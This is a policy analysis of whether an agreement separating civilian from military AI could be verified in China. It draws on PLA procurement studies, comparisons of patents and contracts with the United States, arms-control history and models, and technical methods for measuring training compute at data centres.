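A "nontraditional vendor" is not necessarily a civilian company. Sichuan Tengden, which won six of the contracts, makes military drones. Its founder had been deputy director of a design institute at AVIC, the state-owned aircraft maker, where he helped design fighter jets. Two provincial-level governments invested in the company. It still counts as nontraditional because it does not report being state-owned. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

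Chengdu JOUAV is closer to the kind of company the policy's designers had in mind. It makes drones, cameras and mapping software, and says it has sold to customers in 40 countries. Most of its 12 contracts were for drones and related equipment. PIESAT, a satellite-data company listed in Shanghai, sells software for combining satellite and radar data. It also sells automatic target recognition and combat simulations. One of its PLA contracts, worth $572,622, was for a data analysis and AI applications system, a title that a commercial order could also have.

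iFlytek Digital won 20 contracts, the most of any nontraditional vendor. It was a subsidiary of iFlytek, one of China's best-known speech-recognition companies, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares. The ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership group were iFlytek executives. Two years earlier the American government had put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations named on it. The company had supplied surveillance systems used in Xinjiang and Tibet. The sale may have been an attempt to protect the parent from further sanctions, but the timing alone does not prove that.

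Since the separation, iFlytek Digital has sold the PLA a speech-processing and translation system and a decision-support system, among other products. Speech processing and translation are also the main commercial business of iFlytek, its former parent. An inspector who looked only at iFlytek's contracts would miss these sales. To find out whether the two companies still work together, the inspector would need to know who wrote the software, whose data trained it and where the engineers now work. Share registers would show only who owns the companies.

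Universities are often even harder to classify as civilian or military. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is a civilian institution with an international reputation in AI, and won 15 of the contracts, including one from November 2023 for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. The university has cooperation agreements with AVIC and China's state shipbuilding group, and in 2022 its president praised its work on MCF. Tsinghua University won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. A student at either university could work on such a project and an ordinary conference paper in the same week, using the same computers.

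Some of the universities that won contracts had no public reputation for defence work. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, keeps a tracker that rates Chinese universities by the risk their defence links pose. Of the 51 universities with at least two AI contracts, the tracker rated 29 as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low. The other eight were not listed. One of them, Beijing University of Technology, won a contract for a prototype that helps swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together. East China Normal University, which was rated low risk, won five contracts. This suggests that reputation is a poor guide to which universities do military work. The number of contracts does not show how much of a university's AI research is military, since five contracts could occupy only a handful of people.

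Award notices name the organisation that dealt with the PLA but may leave out its suppliers, which hides part of the private sector's role. *Modernizing a giant* (Dupont-Sinhsattanak, 2025), a study of listed Chinese companies' finances and several cases, found that private firms have entered the defence industry gradually, mainly as suppliers to the large state conglomerates. The conglomerates still receive larger subsidies and remain the only companies able to assemble advanced weapons. Tengden, which sold a complete combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, is a rare exception. If CETC wins a contract and buys the software from a start-up, the notice may credit CETC with all the money. Counts of award notices could therefore understate the private contribution, although the omission of secret contracts probably has the opposite effect.

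### What the PLA asks for

Award notices often contain little about the product beyond a title. The PLA gives more detail in its requests for proposals, the documents that invite companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting.

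Many of these requests have an obvious military purpose, and an inspector who found such a project in a company's files would have little trouble classifying it. The PLA asked for algorithms to recognise submarines from their sound, to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter and to assess damage after a strike. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for ways to detect satellites and jam their signals.

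Other requests describe products that a civilian customer might buy. The PLA wanted software to translate English and Ukrainian documents, transcribe video, forecast fog and waves, detect intruders on a computer network, and recognise the faces and number plates of people entering a base. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that civilian and military uses overlap at sea, for example in tracking fish migrations and underwater vehicles. They assumed that the requests had a military or security purpose because the PLA had made them. That is reasonable for analysts who know the customer, but an inspector looking at the finished software might not know who ordered it.

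Several requests explicitly specified large language models. One was for a system that would gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse the targets of influence operations. Another was for a model that would detect early signs of an infectious-disease outbreak from online data. A third mentioned "large foundation models" for combining video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. A contractor could plausibly build all three by adapting a general-purpose commercial model.

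The PLA's small budgets and short deadlines may push its contractors towards models from the civilian market. Most requests offered relatively little money, and many allowed only three to six months. A company could not train a leading language model from scratch on those terms, but it could fine-tune an existing one. The work needed to turn such a model into a military product would be small and quick.

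Probasco and colleagues interpret the small sums as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems. They also leaned towards including documents that might not involve AI, particularly on space and cyber operations. A request does not show that anyone delivered a working product or that the PLA adopted it. Other scholars will find it hard to check the researchers' judgements, because the requests are no longer online and CSET does not cite individual documents. An inspectorate that relied on public procurement records would have to save them as they appeared.

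### Whether the leading model developers appear

A treaty on advanced AI would mainly concern the companies that train the most capable models. When discussing individual suppliers, McFaul and colleagues do not name DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent or Huawei as winners of PLA contracts. iFlytek, which trains its own language model, is connected to such contracts through its former subsidiary. The suppliers they describe in detail are mostly arms groups, universities, drone makers and firms selling data analysis or simulation.

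The suppliers' locations fit this impression. The researchers identified the headquarters of 331 of the 338 repeat winners, and only five are in Zhejiang, the eastern province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. But a large company could sell through a subsidiary elsewhere, or through a firm whose ownership is unclear. It could also be among the 1,222 organisations that won just one contract.

The requests for proposals are less useful for this question because they describe what the PLA wants before it chooses a supplier. Probasco and colleagues say in their summary that the PLA is using Chinese language models trained on American chips, but they do not name the developers there. If a contractor installed such a model, the award notice would name the contractor, not the developer.

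Another limit is that both datasets end in December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous, in January 2025. They cannot test the American claim about DeepSeek's name in procurement records if most of those records came later, and they would not include Norinco's 2025 vehicle. The absence of the big developers from the suppliers discussed is some evidence that they were not major public contractors in 2023 and 2024, but much weaker evidence about where their models have been used since.

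### Measured against the United States

Every large military buys from commercial firms, so counts of suppliers cannot show whether China's civilian and defence sectors are unusually closely joined. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has compared the two countries across four channels through which these sectors can support each other. The research channel covers scientific work that serves both, such as work at a university laboratory with military funding. The technology and know-how channel covers the movement of inventions, products and skills. Infrastructure covers facilities that both can use, and finance covers capital flowing from civilian investors and markets into defence work.

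Separating these channels helps because a country can do well in one and badly in another. MCF zones, for example, provide shared facilities but do not guarantee shared inventions. Ding found that the overall American integration score was nearly three times China's. This contradicts the common view that technology passes freely from Chinese companies to the military while American firms keep their distance from the Pentagon.

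Such a score depends on which indicators the researcher chooses and how they are weighted, so a threefold difference does not mean that a third as much technology is transferred. Some of Ding's data are also old, and the score may not reflect recent changes such as the growth in AI contracts during 2024. It covers the two economies broadly and does not measure frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Still, the gap is large enough that modest changes in the weights would probably not remove it.

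Patents offer a separate check on Ding's result. In *Guns and butter*, Wang (2025) assembled 116,097 defence-related patents, which he describes as all the active ones published between 2012 and 2022. A patent cites earlier inventions that it builds on or differs from. Wang counted the civilian patents that each defence patent cites, which he calls backward spillover, and the civilian patents that later cite it, which he calls forward spillover. He kept only citations within the same country because he wanted to know how well each country's civilian and defence sectors learn from each other.

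The average American defence patent cites about 9.3 civilian patents, and the average Chinese one about 2.9. By this measure, American arms makers draw more than three times as heavily per patent on their country's civilian inventions. Wang concludes that China can generate knowledge flows on a large scale but does so inefficiently. He thinks that if the trend continues, the United States will have a lasting advantage, especially in its defence sector's ability to use civilian technology.

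Suppose one country publishes 1,000 defence patents that each cite nine civilian patents, and another publishes 5,000 that each cite three. The second country's system is less efficient, because each defence invention draws on a third as much civilian knowledge. But its scale is greater, with 15,000 links between the sectors, compared with 9,000 in the first, so an inspector there would have more links to trace.

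The patent gap may be misleading, and Wang himself calls the measure noisy. American law requires applicants to disclose earlier inventions they know to be relevant, which tends to produce long citation lists in every field, so part of the gap may reflect how lawyers write patents. The measure also leaves out secret inventions and citations to foreign patents. Dupont-Sinhsattanak notes that China's defence industry has historically relied on foreign technology. A Chinese arms maker that built on an American or Japanese civilian patent would add nothing to the Chinese average.

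Patent citations have a more basic weakness when applied to AI, because companies seldom patent trained models and an army can copy a model without citing anything. The patent data also end in 2022, before the PLA's recent interest in language models. Wang looked in detail at drones and missiles, where patents are more informative because the inventions are physical. His figures and Ding's are good evidence that China's defence sector as a whole has absorbed civilian technology less well than America's, but only indirect evidence about the relationship between the PLA and the companies training China's best models.

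### American laboratories and the Pentagon

American AI developers have moved openly into defence work. In June 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. A month later the Pentagon announced agreements with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Under these agreements, the companies would develop AI for national-security tasks, including AI agents that carry out multi-step work with limited supervision.

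The four ceilings add up to $800 million, well above the $535.5 million disclosed in all the Chinese award notices that CSET collected. Each ceiling is almost twice what the 243 nontraditional vendors won in two years. The comparison is rough because a ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend, the Chinese figures omit secret and unpriced contracts, and prices and wages differ between the two countries. But it fits the pattern in Ding's and Wang's results and covers companies that their studies do not. On the public record, leading American developers have larger and more direct military contracts than their Chinese counterparts. If applied to these four American companies, the Pentagon's version of the actor test would classify them all as military.

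In early 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI meanwhile agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic could refuse publicly and challenge the government in court, which a Chinese firm could not count on doing. But it also faced serious pressure for refusing, so the contrast between American consent and Chinese compulsion is not absolute.

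American AI developers are closely tied to their country's armed forces, and outsiders know a good deal about those ties because companies announce contracts, reporters publish the terms and courts hear the disputes. But once a model is on a classified network, a foreign inspector would know as little about how it is used as about how a model is used in a PLA headquarters.

### Why low efficiency does not make separation visible

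Despite its weak score, China only partly separates civilian and military AI work into different organisations. The arms groups and defence universities are known institutions, and treaty inspectors could start with them. But the 25 most successful suppliers in CSET's data won only 23 percent of the contracts. The rest went to more than 1,500 other organisations, many of them small companies with other customers.

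Efficiency also concerns the results of cooperation, while an inspector has to identify the people and machines involved. A joint laboratory that produces nothing useful for the PLA still puts civilian and military researchers in one building, and a private firm that spends a year on a failed targeting system has still mixed military work with its commercial business. Such failures would lower the return on China's policy without making civilian and military work easier to tell apart.

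Poor integration between civilian and defence AI work can make the links between them harder to follow. If the PLA cannot easily buy from a leading developer, a small contractor may adapt that developer's public model, and a state conglomerate may then buy the adapted version and resell it. Each extra company adds another set of records to examine. A direct contract between the PLA and the developer would be more efficient and easier to trace.

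National averages are little help in judging a particular site. Wang's figure of 2.9 could reflect many defence patents that cite no civilian work and a few that depend on it heavily. Similarly, most Chinese AI companies could have nothing to do with the PLA while one leading laboratory works closely with it. Transferring AI may also require much less cooperation than transferring aircraft or missile technology. An aircraft maker needs parts, engineers and maintenance from its suppliers for years, and inefficiency anywhere in that chain will delay it. An army that has downloaded a capable model depends much less on its suppliers, so slow procurement and poor relations with industry may not hold it back.

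## Why mixed civilian and military use makes arms control hard

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that every modern arms-control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use. Governments have still limited warships, missiles and chemical weapons, so mixed use alone cannot explain why an agreement on military AI would be hard to verify in China. In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, the difficulty depends on how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and on how much else the observer would learn by looking.

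### Two properties of a technology

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert a civilian version into a military one. A battleship had heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carried, whereas many military drones look like civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, a state can cheat by passing off military technology as civilian, and its rivals need much closer monitoring to detect the cheating.

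In this theory, integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in both military organisations and the civilian economy. It is high when a technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the host, because inspectors who enter a factory to check one weapon may also learn about other equipment that relies on the same technology, unrelated secrets at the same site, or trade secrets.

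How extensively the civilian and military sectors use a technology is different from civil-military integration, which concerns how much defence and commercial organisations share. Both sectors can use a technology extensively while hardly cooperating.

The two properties give four combinations, shown here with one technology for each.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range rockets after 1970: several treaties, the first without inspections | Warships: treaties that relied on national intelligence |
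| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Space technology after 1970: repeated talks, no new agreement |

Space rockets and ballistic missiles were not always easy to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviets were putting their missiles in hardened silos, while their space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. American intelligence could by then distinguish the two, and the United States dropped its demand for inspections during that decade's arms talks.

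Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States accepted inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because nuclear sites are separate from other military activity and inspectors learn little there about tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

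Inspecting warships under construction would have been risky because it meant letting foreigners into shipyards that also built other vessels. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this risk by having no inspections. Intelligence services could recognise a battleship under construction without them.

Space technology was hard to control because its civilian and military uses were difficult to tell apart and inspections could reveal sensitive information. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections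 might disclose too much about American military and civilian activities in space. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

### How well the theory fits the record

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since the industrial revolution. They started from existing lists of military and civilian innovations and checked their selection against the text of every arms-control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Some technologies changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on distinguishability and integration, then used case studies to examine what had helped or hindered negotiators.

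States reached at least some agreement in all 18 episodes where military technology was easy to distinguish from civilian technology: two where the technology had few uses and 16 where it was widely used in at least one sector. Three of those 16 agreements were terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. States also reached agreements in three of the six episodes where the technology was hard to distinguish and had few military uses. Of the five dead-zone episodes, where the technology was both hard to distinguish and widely used, only biological weapons produced an agreement, and that treaty has no verification system. Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 episodes strongly support their theory, one gives moderate support and five are neutral.

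The fit is impressive, but the same researchers devised the theory and rated the cases. Five episodes are also a small basis for conclusions about the dead zone, and one of them, motor vehicles, may reflect little interest in restraint. According to the results, states considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space weapons, but not on motor vehicles.

Vaynman and Volpe's 24 technologies do not include AI. In an online appendix, they explain that they left out components, means of production and "enabling" technologies that improve other weapons, and their article describes AI as an enabling technology. They rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, but exclude both from the test because states have had little reason to limit them. They predict from their theory that efforts to control AI will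 face insurmountable challenges, but the dataset does not test this prediction directly.

It is still reasonable to predict that AI arms control will be hard, because civilian and military AI are difficult to tell apart by any of the features that distinguish civilian from military versions of other technologies. A file of model weights looks much the same whoever owns it. Civilian and military models can start from the same training run and operate in the same kind of data centre, and fine-tuning can quickly convert one into the other.

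### How much transparency an agreement can bear

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model the conflict between checking and secrecy mathematically. One state could arm in secret while a rival watches. The first state can stay closed, leaving the rival with only its spies and satellites, or it can open itself to inspectors. The rival offers concessions for as long as it sees no cheating. If we ignore the discount on future gains, the first state will keep the agreement when

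[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and k is the cost of trying. G is how much better off the state would be if it succeeded than if its rival caught and punished it. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most the rival can offer as a reward. τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The left side is the reward a cheating state should expect to lose, since in the model successful arming becomes known at once. The right side is the expected net gain from cheating. Better monitoring raises τ and makes cheating less attractive.

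Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military value except whether a state was complying, some level of monitoring would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. But real inspections also reveal information that would help the inspecting rival in a war or an arms race. The rival learns more as its access increases, and eventually it would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. A deal that relies on inspectors is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough transparency to deter cheating.

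Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for hiding weapons work, but it also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons. A state with nothing forbidden to hide may have good reasons to keep inspectors out, so a Chinese refusal to open a laboratory would be weak evidence of cheating.

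In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, with a way to check compliance that protected information about permitted weapons. The Americans had first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that they could not accept such inspections at home. They later proposed access to a single production site and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

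Military-civil fusion could make any inspection plan either too limited to detect violations reliably or too revealing for China to accept, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose China has ten large data centres, one of which might host a forbidden training run. Inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise the run if they visit the right site. The United States wants at least a 60 percent chance of finding it, which requires six visits. Some of the sites also house a secret defence project that a visit would expose. China will accept an inspection plan only if it expects to lose no more than three of these secrets.

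| Invented case | Sites with a defence project | Visits Washington needs | Most visits Beijing accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little fusion | 3 of 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Extensive fusion | 9 of 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Extensive fusion, but inspection rules hide half the secrets | 9 of 10 | 6 | 6 |

With little fusion, Beijing could open every site and reveal only three secrets, so the governments could agree on any number of visits from six to ten. With extensive fusion, six visits would expose 5.4 secrets on average, and no number of visits would satisfy both sides. If the inspection rules kept half the secrets hidden, six visits would expose 2.7 on average, and a deal would be barely possible again.

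In this example, fusion makes arms control harder by reducing how much access Beijing can accept. A separate problem is that military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart. If inspectors recognised a forbidden run only half the time, visiting all ten sites would give them a 50 percent chance of finding it. Washington would consider that too low even if none of the sites held defence secrets.

### The argument against verification in China

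Combining these ideas produces a pessimistic argument:

1. Observers cannot easily tell military AI from civilian AI.
2. MCF deepens the integration of AI in China's armed forces and civilian economy.
3. Inspecting Chinese AI firms would therefore expose defence secrets.
4. China will refuse inspections that expose defence secrets.
5. So nobody can verify a line between civilian and military AI in China.

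The difficulty of telling military AI from civilian AI is the best-supported part of this argument, but it is easy to overstate. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls it "structurally impossible" to restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI, on the grounds that both are the same technology in different settings. But some military AI is easy to recognise. For example, the PLA has requested a system that identifies submarines by their sound, which would have few commercial buyers.

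Nuclear technology also shows that verification can be possible even when civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish. *The Tragedy of Productivity* treats the uses as separable, because power stations use low-enriched uranium while weapons need highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe rate them as hard to distinguish, because the same plant can produce either grade of uranium. Both descriptions are fair, since inspectors can separate the uses, but only by going inside and measuring the material. AI has no obvious equivalent of the enrichment level. Inspectors could perhaps measure the compute used in a training run, but a very large run may be civilian and a small fine-tuning run may be military.

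Access alone does not always solve this problem. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had extensive powers to enter German factories, yet many of the machines they found could make either civilian or military goods. One firm, Rhein-Metall, produced artillery under cover of railway work. Inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits to check that factories had not resumed making arms. British and French officials nevertheless thought the inspections worked, according to Coe and Vaynman.

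The claim that MCF deepens integration confuses two meanings of the word. In Vaynman and Volpe's sense, AI would be highly integrated in China even without MCF, because companies and armies everywhere can use it for many tasks. In the organisational sense, the available measures suggest that China's civilian and defence sectors are less closely joined than America's. MCF can put defence projects in the same buildings as commercial ones, as joint laboratories do. The claim therefore holds for participating firms and universities, but not for Chinese AI as a whole.

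Inspections would expose a firm's defence secrets only if it has some and the inspectors can see them. Many Chinese technology companies probably do no defence work. For those that do, negotiators could look for an equivalent of the missile-factory sensor. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because governments agreed to intrusive inspections of an industry with many trade secrets after limiting what inspectors could do. However, Beijing could not protect its secrets simply by exempting sensitive firms, because Washington would learn from the list of exemptions which firms had them.

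China might not refuse even if some exposure were unavoidable. The Soviet Union resisted inspections for decades, then accepted them in the 1987 missile treaty after its leaders came to believe that the military was objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that extreme shared risks, such as losing control of AI, can lead even rivals to cooperate. An analysis in War on the Rocks found that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones.

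These precedents show that governments can change their minds, but Beijing may not. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider arms control until it catches up with the United States. China's own record with foreign inspectors is more relevant than the Soviet Union's.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because it also depends on verification requiring inspectors inside Chinese firms. The naval treaties operated without inspections. Intelligence agencies might likewise identify a few conspicuous military uses of AI without inspectors, which would verify part of the line.

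An agreement might also avoid having to distinguish civilian from military technology. Coe and Vaynman note that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could in principle have banned all motor vehicles, so that nobody had to tell an army truck from a civilian one, but the economic cost would have been enormous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on general-purpose AI systems, without first separating civilian from military ones. Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although others could then respond only after the damage was done.

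The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that inspectors would find it very hard to verify the separation of civilian and military work inside firms that do both. The main reason is that AI is general-purpose, and a lesser reason is where China does its defence work.

### If Beijing abolished the policy tomorrow

Suppose Beijing sincerely abolished military-civil fusion. Officials would close the commissions, zones and joint laboratories. Universities would give up their defence projects, and the PLA would get its AI only from state arms groups, which would build it on their own computers.

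Inspectors could then visit a commercial data centre without coming across a PLA project, and Beijing would have less reason to keep them out. In the invented example, no site would hold a defence secret, and all ten could open to inspectors. Contracts and joint-laboratory agreements would also become better evidence, because any link between an AI company and the PLA would be suspicious after abolition, whereas today it may be part of an openly promoted policy.

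Separating China's civilian and military AI organisations would not solve the problems that come from AI being general-purpose. The army could still fine-tune a published model on its own machines, and a strategic project under a civilian ministry could still win a decisive advantage. Separation would also not make military AI easier to count, as silos did with missiles, because an engineer can copy a model from a civilian data centre to a military one without rebuilding it.

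Some of the problems come from the Chinese state. Its 2010 mobilisation law lets governments requisition data centres in a crisis. China is also a relatively closed country, and Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are riskier for closed states because they may reveal weaknesses that a free press would already have reported in an open country.

Abolishing military-civil fusion might make an agreement limiting military AI harder to verify, because the PLA's AI work would move to military sites, where foreign inspectors are least welcome. The nuclear deal between Iran and the United States had a similar weakness. It provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

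If China abolished military-civil fusion, foreign governments would need proof that it had really done so. Beijing has already dropped the term "military-civil fusion" from its plans while many of the organisations carried on, so another announcement would persuade few people.

Military-civil fusion worsens a problem that would exist without it. A Chinese inspector at an American developer with a Pentagon contract would have the same difficulty telling whether a general-purpose model was military. Ending military-civil fusion would make it easier to admit inspectors, but would help them much less in determining a training run's purpose.

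### When better monitoring reveals more

Sensors and secure chips could check a data centre without sending people through it. But in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman warned that technologies that improve monitoring do not always make arms control easier. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies a similar warning to AI and argues that better monitoring can prompt new objections to it.

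One example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run, civilian or military, above a set amount of compute. This would warn each side of the other's progress without capping it. Yet the same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Monitors who examined the cluster's chips, network traffic and workload could learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power and which sites support defence work. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments.

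AI adds to the danger because software that detects a forbidden run can also be used to draw these other inferences. A government would have to consider what its rival, with better systems, might extract from the stored data years later.

Daley expects the resulting fears to reinforce one another. A government that worries about spying gives monitors less data, which leaves the other side less sure of compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

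Technical experts cannot settle a dispute over verification alone, because someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and both numbers were political judgements about how much of that doubt to accept. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

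To slow this cycle, Daley proposes a requirement he calls "filterability". A monitoring system's technical and institutional design should let it show whether the host is complying without revealing other secrets, so that the host does not have to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. The host should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. Designers would need to test how much secret information leaks when monitors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other sources.

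Nobody has shown that filtering would work against a hostile state. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited tasks, and concedes that some leakage is unavoidable. Filtering also cannot restrict what intelligence agencies learn by other means. His whole case assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. A government that expected its lead in AI to be decisive would have little reason to join, even if the filter worked well.

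The feedback loop could plausibly cause talks to fail, but it is not inevitable. In the missile negotiations of the 1980s, negotiators reduced the fear of spying by designing a narrower form of monitoring, and both sides accepted some remaining doubt.

Military-civil fusion (MCF) would make it harder to limit what inspections reveal at sites that do both civilian and military work. At a purely commercial data centre, a report of total computing use would reveal only business information. If the PLA used part of the data centre, the total would include its work, and changes over time might show when a military project began or ended. China could protect that information by moving defence work to separate machines, but inspectors would then need another way to learn what those machines were doing.

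## What inspectors could learn about a training run

Even if a data centre kept defence and commercial work on separate machines, inspectors would still have to find out what each machine was doing. They could learn some things from a satellite photograph, others only from a sensor clamped to a chip's power cable, and others only from the training data, the finished model or the people who use it. The evidence that is easier to get mostly concerns the size of a training run. Evidence of its purpose is harder to get because companies and armies keep it secret.

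MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, lists three things that are useful for a verifier to know: where the AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting models can do. The list does not include what a model is intended for.

| Layer | What inspectors could observe | State of the methods | Evidence of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
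| Building and power | Location, size, electricity use | Satellites and meters exist; detecting training from a site's power is a simulation so far | Very little |
| Chips | How many there are and who owns them | Proposals, with nuclear precedents | Very little |
| Total compute | How much calculation took place | Designs with unsolved measurement problems | Little |
| Training or serving | Whether a chip is building a model or running one | Laboratory tests on single chips | Little |
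| Training data | What went into the model | Experiments; full cryptographic proofs only for small models | Often strong |
| Tested abilities | What the finished model can do | Tests exist; private testing has had a demonstration | Strong for narrow models, weak for general ones |
| Users | Who uses the model, and for what | Ordinary records and interviews | Strongest |

### From the building to the chips

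Satellites can photograph a large data centre and its power lines, and infrared images can show the heat it gives off. Inspectors could also check the building's design during construction to make sure that it contains no hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear plants. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, treats these methods as supplements, because none of them can establish on its own whether a state is complying. Satellite photographs, for example, cannot show whether the computers inside are training a model, using a finished model to answer requests, or forecasting the weather.

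The electricity supply to a site limits how many chips the site can run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 15-megawatt supply can support at most 10,000 chips.

Power use might also show what kind of work the site mainly does. Training repeats the same cycle of calculation, so electricity demand can rise and fall in a regular pulse. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes software that tracks this pulse as its timing drifts and smaller jobs run in the background. The tests used simulated power records, so they do not show that the software would work on a real site's meter. Even a successful detection would show only that a large training run was under way.

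To count chips, inspectors could follow random samples of them from the factory to their destruction, using serial numbers, cameras and visits. Baker and colleagues think this could show that nobody had gathered large numbers of chips in an undeclared data centre. Chips already in use are harder to account for. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Negotiators would also have to decide which chips to count. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

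A chip count gives inspectors a ceiling on compute. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they can do at most

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The true figure could be anything below that. To narrow it down, inspectors would compare the operator's account of its work with sensor readings. Baker and colleagues describe three warning signs, which are that the declared work ran more slowly than it should have, that the chips drew more power than the work needed, or that the detailed pattern of chip activity did not fit the work. Recognizing any of these depends on predicting how a given job should behave on given hardware, which remains an open research problem. Precise accounting might also need a sensor on every chip, which would mean millions of sensors. Fitting one to each rack of servers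 would be cheaper but would leave a wider margin of error.

Training compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Daley notes that newer models can gain abilities by doing more calculation while they answer, with no new training run. He defends a compute threshold as a practical near-term warning signal, not as a limit on capability.

Very occasionally, the size of a training run indicates its purpose. Baker and colleagues give the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent a billion dollars' worth of compute on weather simulation. Inspectors would be right to doubt this because it makes no commercial sense. But their doubt would come from comparing the amount of compute with the company's business, and a plausible civilian explanation would remove it. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024) considers compute the most promising of a model's inputs for telling civilian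 from military work, but his own example shows how little it reveals, because the machines that model the climate can also simulate a military campaign.

### Telling training from serving

A company that serves a chatbot to millions of people may use as many chips as one training a new model. Inspectors enforcing an agreement on training runs would need to tell the two apart, preferably without reading the company's files.

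In a laboratory test described in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe on the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, an advanced AI chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or served 17 language models or did 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the samples into training, serving and other work with 97 percent accuracy, including for previously unseen models. Training was recognisable largely by the point in each cycle when the chip updates the model's weights.

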